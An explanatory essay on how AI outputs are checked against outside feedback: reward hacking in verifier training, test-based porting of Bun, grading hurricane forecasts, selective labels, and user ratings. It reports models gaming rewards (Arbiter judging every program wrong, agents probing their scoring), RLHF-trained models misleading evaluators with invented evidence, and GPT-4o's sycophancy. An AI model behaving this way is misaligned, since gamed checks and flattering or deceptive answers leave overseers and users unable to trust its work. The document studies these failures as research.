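Reward hacking means satisfying a check without doing the task it was supposed to measure. Omitting the $50 minimum from a program may be an ordinary mistake that the tests happen to miss. Reward hacking is more systematic, because training or the search for a high score leads the model to the flaw in the check. Examples include Egashira and colleagues' models, which learned to write "python" followed by an arbitrary number, and the models that copied past fixes on SWE-Bench Pro. In a July 2026 evaluation, agents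 sought information about how they were being scored.

Such flaws are common enough that Bercovich and other researchers have published a dataset of 331 hackable environments, with records of 3,632 exploits. Bercovich recommends checking whether an agent could earn the reward in each environment without doing the task.

When Deng and colleagues began training Arbiter, they rewarded the model only for correctly judging whether a program was right or wrong. About 85 percent of the training programs were wrong, so a model could earn about 85 percent of the maximum reward by calling every program wrong without examining it. The model drifted toward this shortcut. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56 and 58 percent. Its average use of testing tools fell from 4.9 times per program to less than one, and the share of attempts that used no tools rose from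 45 percent to more than 70 percent.

The researchers then changed the rewards. Correctly calling a program wrong now earned only 0.05 points. The model could earn another 0.15 for producing a valid test input, 0.75 if that input made the program fail, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. A model that called every program wrong without evidence would now average about 0.04 points instead of 0.85. Training with the new rewards raised the model's accuracy from 71.4 to 87.4 percent on 900 programs written for USACO problems. A third of the programs were correct.

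A claim that a program is wrong can be checked if it comes with a counterexample. No similar evidence exists for a claim that a program is right, so Arbiter could guess "accepted" and earn full reward if the program passed the official tests. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting half a point whenever it accepted a wrong program. On the harder contest problems, this raised the share of accepted programs that were right from 77.8 to 81.0 percent, but lowered the share of right programs that the model accepted from 76.7 to 62.9 percent. They left the penalty out of the final version.

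Another defense is to attack the check before a model does. In VerifierBench, the AI-written checks accepted between 0.8 and 13.6 percent of the attacks, depending on the model that wrote them. These figures measure how easy the checks are to fool, not how often models try to fool them. GPT-5.6-sol's checks were the hardest to fool, but they also rejected many valid solutions. Bercovich advises rerunning a normal solution after closing a loophole, because the fix may have made the task impossible.

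### Porting Bun to Rust

Tests are especially useful for porting, which means rewriting a program in another language without changing its behavior. The old program supplies the expected results. If the landlord already has a billing program and wants it in a new language, they can run both versions on every past payment and look for differences, without anyone having to interpret the lease. Any difference is an error in the new program, because in a port the old one is right by definition. Normally, a disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong.

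*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, was ported to Rust in 11 days with Claude writing the code. The original was about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that a small team would have needed a year to do the rewrite. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

Bun's tests contain about a million assertions about what the program should do. They are written in TypeScript, so they could run against the new Rust version without being rewritten. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor because the tests could serve as a conformance suite, a standard that any version of a program has to meet. He also notes that the developers of the Ladybird web browser began their own AI-assisted move to Rust with parts of its JavaScript engine that were fairly self-contained and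 had extensive tests.

The tests missed some of Bun's memory bugs, which were the reason for the port. Bun kept having bugs such as using memory after releasing it or never releasing it. Sumner's team ran the tests with a memory-error detector on every change and fed Bun automatically generated inputs around the clock, but such bugs still got through. Many of them need an unlucky sequence of events. For example, Bun could crash if a program reset a compression stream while it was still writing data.

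Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. It can't catch all of them, partly because the port contains some sections of code marked "unsafe". Sumner therefore had at least two other instances of Claude review each change and look for reasons it was wrong. In one change that compiled without errors, they noticed that Bun would release memory while another library was still using it. After Bun adopted the Rust version, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and dealt with the findings, according to a passage from Sumner's post that skybrian quotes.

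Tests can also miss smaller differences between languages. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a whole number. All three gave the obvious translation, which matches the original on ordinary numbers. But whole numbers in C have a fixed maximum, and the language doesn't define what happens when a program adds one to it, while Python returns a larger number. A test suite would reveal the difference only if it included that maximum.

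A port that passes its tests is only as correct as the original program. If the landlord's old program charged an unlawful fee, a new program that charged the lawful amount would fail the tests.

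## Logs, measurements and later events

Sumner's team tested the Rust version of Bun against the old program, which they treated as correct. A forecaster has no such reference, because the event hasn't happened yet. A forecast can be graded only once the outcome is known, and by then someone has often already acted on the forecast.

Hurricane forecasting is one of the clearest examples of a task that later events can grade. Forecasters publish the storm's predicted position and wind speed for each of the next several days, so nobody can adjust the numbers afterward. The forecast's track error is the distance between the predicted center and the actual one. The forecast can't change the storm's path, and competing models can be tested on the same storm. Experts estimate the storm's actual position and strength from aircraft, satellites and other instruments. The uncertainty in position is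 usually small compared with the error of a three-day forecast, but wind speed is harder to measure accurately.

### The 2026 hurricane results

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (August 2026) summarized a paper in *Nature* on the company's AI weather model. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The main baseline for track was the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' set of physics-based forecasts, and the baseline for intensity (wind speed) was HWRF, a specialized American hurricane model. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model was off by around 100 kilometers in position and 11 knots in wind speed.

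A test on past storms is weaker than a live one because developers can find out what happened while they are still making choices about the model. In WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Miami hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports live results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through September 6. DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center by up to 30 percent at five days. Its intensity forecasts only matched the official ones, and HCCA, a method that blends the leading models and corrects their biases, performed best.

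Lowry writes that DeepMind beat all other publicly available track guidance, but the data left out the European Centre's physics-based and AI models. The official forecast is also an unusual baseline, because the National Hurricane Center's forecasters can see DeepMind's output and give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. Still, this was DeepMind's second good season. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* quotes the center's finding that in the eastern Pacific in 2025, DeepMind beat the official forecast and every blend of models at two to five days.

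An early, correct forecast of a single storm can be impressive, but it is weak evidence of a model's skill, because with enough models and storms, some model will get some storm right early by luck. Hurricane Isaias, for example, hit Florida near Destin in October 2026. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models initially pointed to southeastern Louisiana.

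### Scoring a probability

DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm. If 200 of them bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the forecast is in effect a 20 percent chance of such winds there. A single storm can't prove that forecast wrong, because a 20 percent chance is compatible with the winds hitting the town or missing it.

Forecasters therefore score many probabilities together. A common method is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives a town these chances of hurricane-force winds from five storms:

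| Storm | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Hit | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| B | 60% | Miss | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| C | 20% | Miss | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| D | 10% | Miss | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| E | 10% | Miss | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.43, so the Brier score is 0.43 / 5 = 0.086. Whether that is good depends on what it is compared with. If one storm in five hits such towns, a forecaster who knew only that rate could say 20 percent every time and score 0.16. The model's score is 46 percent lower. But according to WPLG Local 10, the European Centre's AI model forecast intensity less accurately in 2025 than simple climatology, which predicts from what storms have typically done in the past.

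The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only p, and the score is lowest when p equals q. A developer can therefore train a model on this score without teaching it to overstate its confidence, which isn't true of a reward that counts only whether the answer was right. The remaining term, q(1 − q), depends on how uncertain the event is, so two forecasters' scores are comparable only if they forecast the same events.

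### What a system did and what happened next

Outside weather forecasting, much of the feedback comes from logs. Some logs record what a system did, so people can check its account of its own actions against them. If a landlord's billing agent reports sending 400 bills and the mail server's log lists 392, the report is wrong. Other logs record what happened afterward, so people can check whether the action worked. The landlord's bank statement shows who paid, but not whether the agent sent the bills it reported sending.

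Logs of a system's actions, which some laws require companies to keep, are external feedback only if the system can't write or edit them. An agent's transcript only partly qualifies, because the surrounding software records the commands the agent ran and their results, but the model writes the explanation of why it ran them.

A biological finding that Anthropic announced in September 2026 involved both jobs. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One report described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene is next to a long row of repeated DNA, much like the repeats in CRISPR,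 the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic named the new system ART.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues use the session transcripts as evidence that Claude found ART by reading the DNA directly. One agent wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye", but by itself that remark is just the model's account of what it did. The transcripts are better evidence that the agent then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Yoon and colleagues also traced this direct reading to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

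The transcripts can't settle a dispute about where the idea came from. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that an expert at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched his team's work, which the team had been sharing with Claude. A complete log of the 21.5 hours would show what the agents read and ran, but not everything that had shaped the model beforehand.

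### An enzyme with no known function

Checking whether ART exists is much easier than checking what it does. Anyone with the DNA sequences can look for the enzyme's gene, the partner gene beside it and the 3 to 21 repeats. Anthropic's scientists also found in the laboratory that cells copy the repeats into separate short RNAs. In previously published data on one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. If the Copenhagen team did find the same system independently, that weakens Anthropic's claim to have been first but makes the system more likely to be real.

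None of these checks shows what the enzyme does. The team acknowledges in the preprint that it hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs. To find out, biologists might disable the enzyme's gene and see how the infection changes, which takes longer than searching a database. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), last updated on October 28, still lists the function as unknown. ART is worth studying because it resembles CRISPR, but the checks on its existence aren't evidence that it will be useful.

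### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

A log of outcomes shows what happened after an action, but not what would have happened without it. Suppose a landlord has 400 tenants, each with a 10 percent chance of paying late in any month. In January, 40 pay late. The landlord has a model write stern reminders to those 40, and only four of them pay late in February. The reminders may have done nothing, since about four of any 40 tenants would have been late that month, but someone reading only the log could conclude that they prevented 90 percent of late payments.

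This is regression to the mean. People tend to intervene when results are unusually bad, and unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Before-and-after comparisons can also go wrong when something else changes at the same time. Even if the landlord had written to everyone, a tax refund arriving in February could have produced the same improvement.

A controlled experiment deals with both problems. The landlord picks 200 tenants at random to get the new reminder and sends the other 200 the old one in the same month. Tax refunds and bad luck then affect both groups about equally, so a large difference between them probably comes from the reminder. Internet companies constantly run such experiments, usually called A/B tests. They often begin with a small share of users, so that a bad version harms few people before engineers withdraw it.

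Small experiments give weaker evidence than people expect. Suppose 20 tenants pay late with the old reminder and 14 pay late in an equal-sized group with the new one. That is 30 percent fewer late payers, but a gap that large would turn up by chance about a third of the time if the two reminders worked equally well. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop in late payers from 10 to 7 percent, the landlord would need around 1,350 tenants in each group.

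Hurricane forecasters don't need a control group because they aren't trying to change the storm. But forecasts still need to be compared on the same storms, as in the comparison between DeepMind and the official forecast, because one season's storms may be harder to predict than another's. A difference between a new model's errors in 2026 and an old model's in 2025 might come from the storms rather than the models.

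### When the answer comes late

A five-day forecast can be graded after five days, but a forecast of whether a tenant will complete a one-year lease takes a year to grade. By then the developer may have replaced the model, so the feedback would apply to a system no longer in use.

This happens even with hurricane forecasts. The Nature paper evaluated WeatherNext Cyclones, but Google DeepMind had already put a later update, WeatherNext 2, into operation. By September 2026 the company was running experimental forecasts with WeatherNext 3. The newer models may well be better, but each one's forecasts have to be checked separately.

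Developers can shorten the wait by testing on old records. After its AI model forecast intensity poorly, the European Centre introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season. WPLG Local 10 adds that this matters only if the improvement carries over to future years. The Centre designed the correction in response to errors it saw in 2025, so a test on that season probably overstates the improvement.

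Delay also makes it harder to learn from the result. If a tenant leaves after a year in which an agent wrote 12 bills, answered 30 questions and scheduled two repairs, the departure is a single piece of feedback on all of those actions, and somebody still has to work out which of them, if any, caused it.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank that refuses someone a loan never finds out whether they would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and co-authors studied this problem in *The selective labels problem* (2017). A "label" is the recorded outcome used to test a prediction, and it is selective because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

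Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and makes 600 loans, of which 30 go unpaid, a default rate of 5 percent. A new model would also approve 600 loans: 500 that the bank made, 15 of which went unpaid, and 100 to people the bank refused. The model's default rate would have been 2.5 percent (15 of 600) if all of those 100 people had repaid, and 19.2 percent (115 of 600) if none had. It would have been lower than the bank's if fewer than 15 of them had defaulted, but the bank has no record of how people it refused would have repaid.

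A bank can use accepted borrowers to estimate how refused applicants with the same income and credit history would have behaved, but only if it based its decisions entirely on recorded facts. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the possibility that a decision maker such as a judge saw something that isn't in the data. If a loan officer turned down applicants who seemed evasive about their jobs, the refused applicants may be riskier than accepted borrowers with the same records.

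*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of software that predicts whether defendants will fail to appear in court if a judge releases them before trial. Past data include this outcome only for defendants whom a judge released. A model might recommend releasing many of the others, and the data would contain no missed court dates among them because they were in jail.

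Lakkaraju and co-authors suggested using differences in leniency among judges. If courts assign cases roughly at random, researchers can take the defendants released by the most lenient judges, have the model choose which of them to detain, and compare the results with those of stricter judges. This tests the model on observed outcomes, but it can't test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judges did. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some people are such obvious refusals that no human would approve them, so they never appear in the labeled data.

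Another approach uses experts' agreement as a substitute label. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) considers hotlines for reporting child maltreatment, where outcomes are known only for calls that staff chose to investigate. In simulations with outcomes missing in this way, combining observed outcomes with experts' judgments gave the best results in every case except the method's known failure mode. This seems reasonable when the experts have good grounds for agreeing. But on calls labelled by agreement, the model has only been checked against the experts, so if they all overlook the same kind of danger, a model that also overlooks it will be graded as correct.

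The most direct solution is to approve some applicants at random. A bank can afford to lend small sums to a few people it would normally refuse, but randomly ignoring reports of child abuse to collect data is much harder to defend.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a model predicts that a tenant will pay late, so the landlord calls to remind them and they pay on time. The bank statement makes the prediction look wrong, although it may have been right when the model made it and it prompted the call that led to the on-time payment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where doctors predict a disease partly to prevent it.

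A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If the landlord responds to the prediction by demanding a larger deposit, the tenant may run out of money and pay late, which makes the prediction look accurate. Similarly, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that price estimates from Zillow, a property website, affect what houses sell for. A small gap between estimate and sale price could therefore mean that Zillow judged the house well or that the buyer and seller believed the estimate.

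Perdomo and co-authors developed a general framework, called performative prediction, for cases where a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this much older worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Three later scholars showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast will still come true after people have reacted to it.

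Traffic gives a simple example. Suppose a road has a 90 percent chance of a jam if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points of forecast probability persuade enough drivers to stay away to lower the real chance by 5 points. If p is the published chance, the real chance is:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p

If the real chance of a traffic jam is 0.9 − 0.5p when an app forecasts a chance of p, a forecast of 90 percent makes the real chance only 45 percent. The forecast stays correct when p = 0.9 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6, so the road jams on 60 percent of the days when the app announces a 60 percent chance.

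Forecasts can be accurate even when they change the outcome, but accuracy may then be the wrong goal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that developers can always find such calibrated predictions efficiently, but warns that they aren't always desirable. For example, a tenant might pay late if the landlord demands the deposit and on time otherwise. If the landlord demands it only when the prediction is "late", either prediction will turn out to be accurate. A check that measures only accuracy would score both the same, though predicting "late" harms the tenant. A system trained on that score could learn to prefer predictions that push people into predictable behavior.

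Retraining can make things worse. If the landlord's reminder calls work, the new data will show that tenants like these pay on time. A model trained on those data may stop flagging them, and if the landlord then stops calling, they will start paying late again. To avoid this, the landlord has to log the calls as well as the payments, and should preferably skip calling a few flagged tenants, chosen at random.

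A forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* goes too far in claiming that every prediction about people affects the outcome. Forecasts about things other than people can also have this problem. A hurricane forecast doesn't move the storm, but it may lead a city to evacuate. The forecast can therefore be graded fairly by its track error but not by the number of deaths, which a good warning lowers.

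### Rare disasters

The most important outcomes are often too rare to score. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* defines rapid intensification as a rise in a hurricane's winds of at least 35 miles per hour within 24 hours, which can turn a weak storm into a major one overnight. Melissa intensified rapidly in 2025 before hitting Jamaica at Category 5, the highest level, and the company's model predicted the intensification.

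DeepMind generated 50 scenarios per storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, partly to capture rare extremes. If an outcome has a 1-in-200 chance, 50 scenarios will miss it about 78 percent of the time, whereas 1,000 will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. However, more scenarios only give a more precise estimate of the model's own prediction. To check whether events that the model puts at 1 in 200 happen that often, someone would have to compare many hundreds of such forecasts with what later happened.

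Average scores barely distinguish good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If a disaster strikes once in 1,000 cases, a forecaster who always gives it a zero percent chance gets an average Brier score of 0.001, while one who correctly gives it a 0.1 percent chance gets 0.000999. Some forecasters instead use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty if an event happens after being given a zero percent chance. This score clearly separates the two forecasters, but only after a disaster has happened.

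The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Suppose the landlord wants to be 95 percent confident that an agent sending out bills causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 bills. The agent would have to send about 30,000 bills without a disaster, assuming each bill carries the same independent risk. With 400 tenants billed monthly, that would take more than six years. In the meantime, the landlord could look for milder failures, such as eviction notices that the agent drafted but a filter blocked. These are more common and so easier to count, but an agent with few of them might still have a rare, catastrophic fault of a different kind.

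### Measuring a stand-in

Near misses and user ratings stand in for what people care about. Even track error is a stand-in, because people want forecasts so they can decide when to board up their windows and leave.

In early September 2026, Hurricane Lowell brushed the western Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau after its track shifted east. DeepMind's forecasts had much lower track errors for the storm than the official forecast. But they shifted erratically at first, while the official forecast moved steadily east. According to WPLG Local 10, James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center who compiled the data, thought the official forecast had converged on the track faster and with more consistent timing.

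An emergency manager who orders an evacuation on one forecast and cancels it on the next may do more harm than one who uses a slightly less accurate but steadier forecast. Average track error doesn't measure steadiness, so a developer who optimized a model for that number alone would have no reason to make its forecasts steadier. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, leaving specialists to decide which to believe and how to blend them.

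A grader could also score steadiness, for example by measuring how far each forecast moves from the one before. But a model could do well on that measure by keeping its forecast the same when the storm turns. Someone has to decide how many miles of error to accept for a steadier forecast, because that can't be worked out from the storm's track.

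## What users can and cannot tell

Most AI outputs cannot be checked against anything as definite as the path a storm took. For a reminder letter or a piece of advice, the only outside feedback may come from the person who asked for it.

Developers collect this feedback in several ways, each measuring something different. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how a user felt about an answer, usually just after reading it, and many users never click. An edit shows what the user wanted changed, as when the landlord asks for a reminder to a late tenant and replaces "legal action" with "a quick call". An acceptance rate counts how often users keep a suggestion, such as a line of code, but some of those users checked it and others barely looked. Repeat use shows that people find a product worth returning to, which can be true of a flattering product as well as an accurate one.

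All of this counts as external feedback because it comes from the user rather than the model, but users can only report what they are able to notice.

### What a buyer can judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good before paying, but they have to use an experience good to find out how good it is. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, such as repairs, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use.

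A credence good can work and still be a bad purchase. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a car that needs only a motor adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs again and the owner can't tell that a cheaper repair would have worked. The owner's satisfaction is evidence that the problem is gone, but not that the mechanic chose the right repair.

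With an AI answer, the equivalent of buying is relying on it:

| Output | Class for most users | Who could judge it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Translated menu | Experience good: they find out when the dish arrives | A restaurant owner who reads both languages |
| Travel plan | Experience good: they find out when they travel | Someone who knows the route |
| Tax opinion | Credence good: the tax office may never examine the return | A tax accountant |
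| Medical reassurance | Credence good: many symptoms go away whether or not the advice was right | A doctor |

The class therefore depends on the user as well as the task. The menu is a search good for the restaurant owner, who can read the translation before printing it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with medical training might face no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may be healthier, but the gap would also appear if informed patients turned down operations they didn't need.

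Whether users can judge an output also depends on whether they will pay to have it checked. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models a customer who can pay to check an expert's recommendation. A tax opinion may be a credence good for one user and not for another only because the other is willing to pay an accountant for a second opinion.

A single output can also have qualities of every class, so *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommends classifying a good's attributes instead of the whole good. A diner can see at once whether a translated menu is readable, and finds out when the food arrives whether "chicken" meant chicken. But a diner who avoids pork for religious reasons may never find out whether the broth contained any, so a thumbs-up for the translation doesn't show that it was right about the broth.

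### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI began using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward in training GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, recognized the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

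OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which looked beneficial on its own. It initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the clicks, though OpenAI thinks they probably made the problem worse.

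Most of the checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Only some expert testers had doubts, saying that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

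The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. If users' clicks had pushed the model toward answers people like, asking more users whether they liked the answers would mostly repeat the same check. The landlord makes a similar mistake by letting one model write both the late-fee program and its tests.

### Training on approval

Users may also approve of wrong answers, and training can make this more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the most popular way to refine a chatbot. In the usual version, people rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

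The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings by evaluators | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
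| Reading questions, public votes between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training made the outputs barely more accurate, if at all. It mainly raised *b*, the chance that a wrong output passes. After the model trained on their ratings, evaluators were wrong more than half the time on the reading questions. Each question had two possible answers, so they would have done better by guessing at random.

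After training, the reading model still invented evidence, but more convincingly, and its arguments were more consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's but failed the evaluator's first test.

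The conditions made it easy to mislead people. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words, which is too little time to read it. Those checking programs had ten minutes. The reward for programs came from tests that the researchers chose to imitate how people check code, not from human ratings. Still, when the researchers rewarded real correctness, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

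Newer work suggests that much of models' sycophancy develops before they are trained on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. One of its three tests counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. When the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

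The largest increase from any later stage came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when one model's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent. These results may not apply to GPT-4o, whose developers added clicks from live users. But the results suggest that a developer can't eliminate flattery just by ignoring clicks.

### How often users defer

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of deference in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

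AI models sorted the conversations to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those that were barely relevant to the question, such as purely technical requests, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on several scales. Three scales measured a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Four others measured circumstances that might make such distortion more likely, including "authority projection", or treating Claude as an authority. The software then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group.

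On a test set, more than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have received a moderate or severe rating.

According to Anthropic's summary, authority projection was mild in about 1 conversation in 175, moderate in 1 in 8,500 and severe in 1 in 3,900. In a mild case, a user might tell Claude "you're the expert on this". In some severe cases, users called it "Master" and asked permission for basic decisions. Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations by the role Claude played. In the largest group, Claude was an expert or mentor. The next largest group consisted of classifier errors, in which users had placed themselves above Claude,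 for example by making it call them "Master".

So the moderate and severe figures overstate how often users openly submitted to Claude. But all of the figures probably understate how often people treat its answers as authoritative, because someone can read a tax opinion, believe it and file a return without writing anything that shows deference.

About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

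To gauge users' opinions, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This finding concerns potential distortion, not authority projection itself.

When a conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually happened, approval fell below average for value judgments and actions. Some of these users had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and regretted it. Approval stayed above average for beliefs, even though some users had ended relationships or lost money after adopting a false belief.

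Nobody rated the same conversation twice, so the study doesn't show individual users changing their minds. The fall in approval is partly circular because the classifier often identified a distorted action by the user's regret, as in "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The result for beliefs is more informative because a user with a false belief can sincerely give a thumbs-up until something corrects the belief.

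Other signals would have missed these problems too. An acceptance rate counts a message sent without edits as a success, even if the user regrets sending it an hour later. Some users consulted Claude before almost every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first. Judged only by repeat use, these users would appear very satisfied.

Sharma and colleagues tested a training signal used at Anthropic, a preference model trained to predict which answers people prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite unhealthy reliance and had the model pick the best of up to 32 responses to each. Its picks encouraged reliance about as often as random picks did, so it didn't simply follow users' clicks. On these artificial prompts, the model neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse.

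### What users know best

For some qualities, the user's opinion is close to the ground truth. No expert knows better than the landlord whether a reminder sounds like the landlord, or better than a traveler whether a plan feels rushed. OpenAI said in its first statement that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all.

Users also notice faults that models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), two models revised answers from real conversations, with and without the user's written complaint. The complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one. Replacing users with a model judge would have lost much of this information. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem,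 the judge preferred it in 34 percent of cases for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one.

In these conversations, though, "fixed" mostly meant that the revision did what the user asked, so a revision that followed a mistaken complaint could also count. A model decided whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a person's. The researchers also had a model plant known errors in other answers, and complaints again helped, by 9 points for the larger model and 35 for the smaller. But the model that planted the errors also wrote those complaints, so the test shows that models can use accurate feedback but doesn't show whether users can supply it.

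About half of the real complaints were personal. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan. That is a good reason to change this user's recipe but not everyone's, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another model to filter out such complaints.

Even when users judge tone correctly, training on their judgment can have side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained this way became both less reliable and more sycophantic. A developer who rewards warmth therefore needs a separate check on accuracy.

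### Asking better questions, and asking later

The simplest improvement is to ask users only about what they can judge. A developer can ask users whether a tax opinion was clear and have an accountant grade whether it was correct. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let testers' doubts block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some releases early and give direct feedback.

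A developer can also help users judge more. Dulleck and Kerschbamer quote the advice to ask a mechanic for the part he replaced. The old part shows that he replaced it, and an owner who knows about cars may be able to tell whether it was broken. Similarly, a user can ask for the paragraph of tax law behind an opinion, though it may take an accountant to tell whether it applies.

Another option is to ask users again once they know the consequences. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users periodically and that developers train models on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction, but they didn't test either idea. Asking about a travel plan after the trip would be more informative than asking before it.

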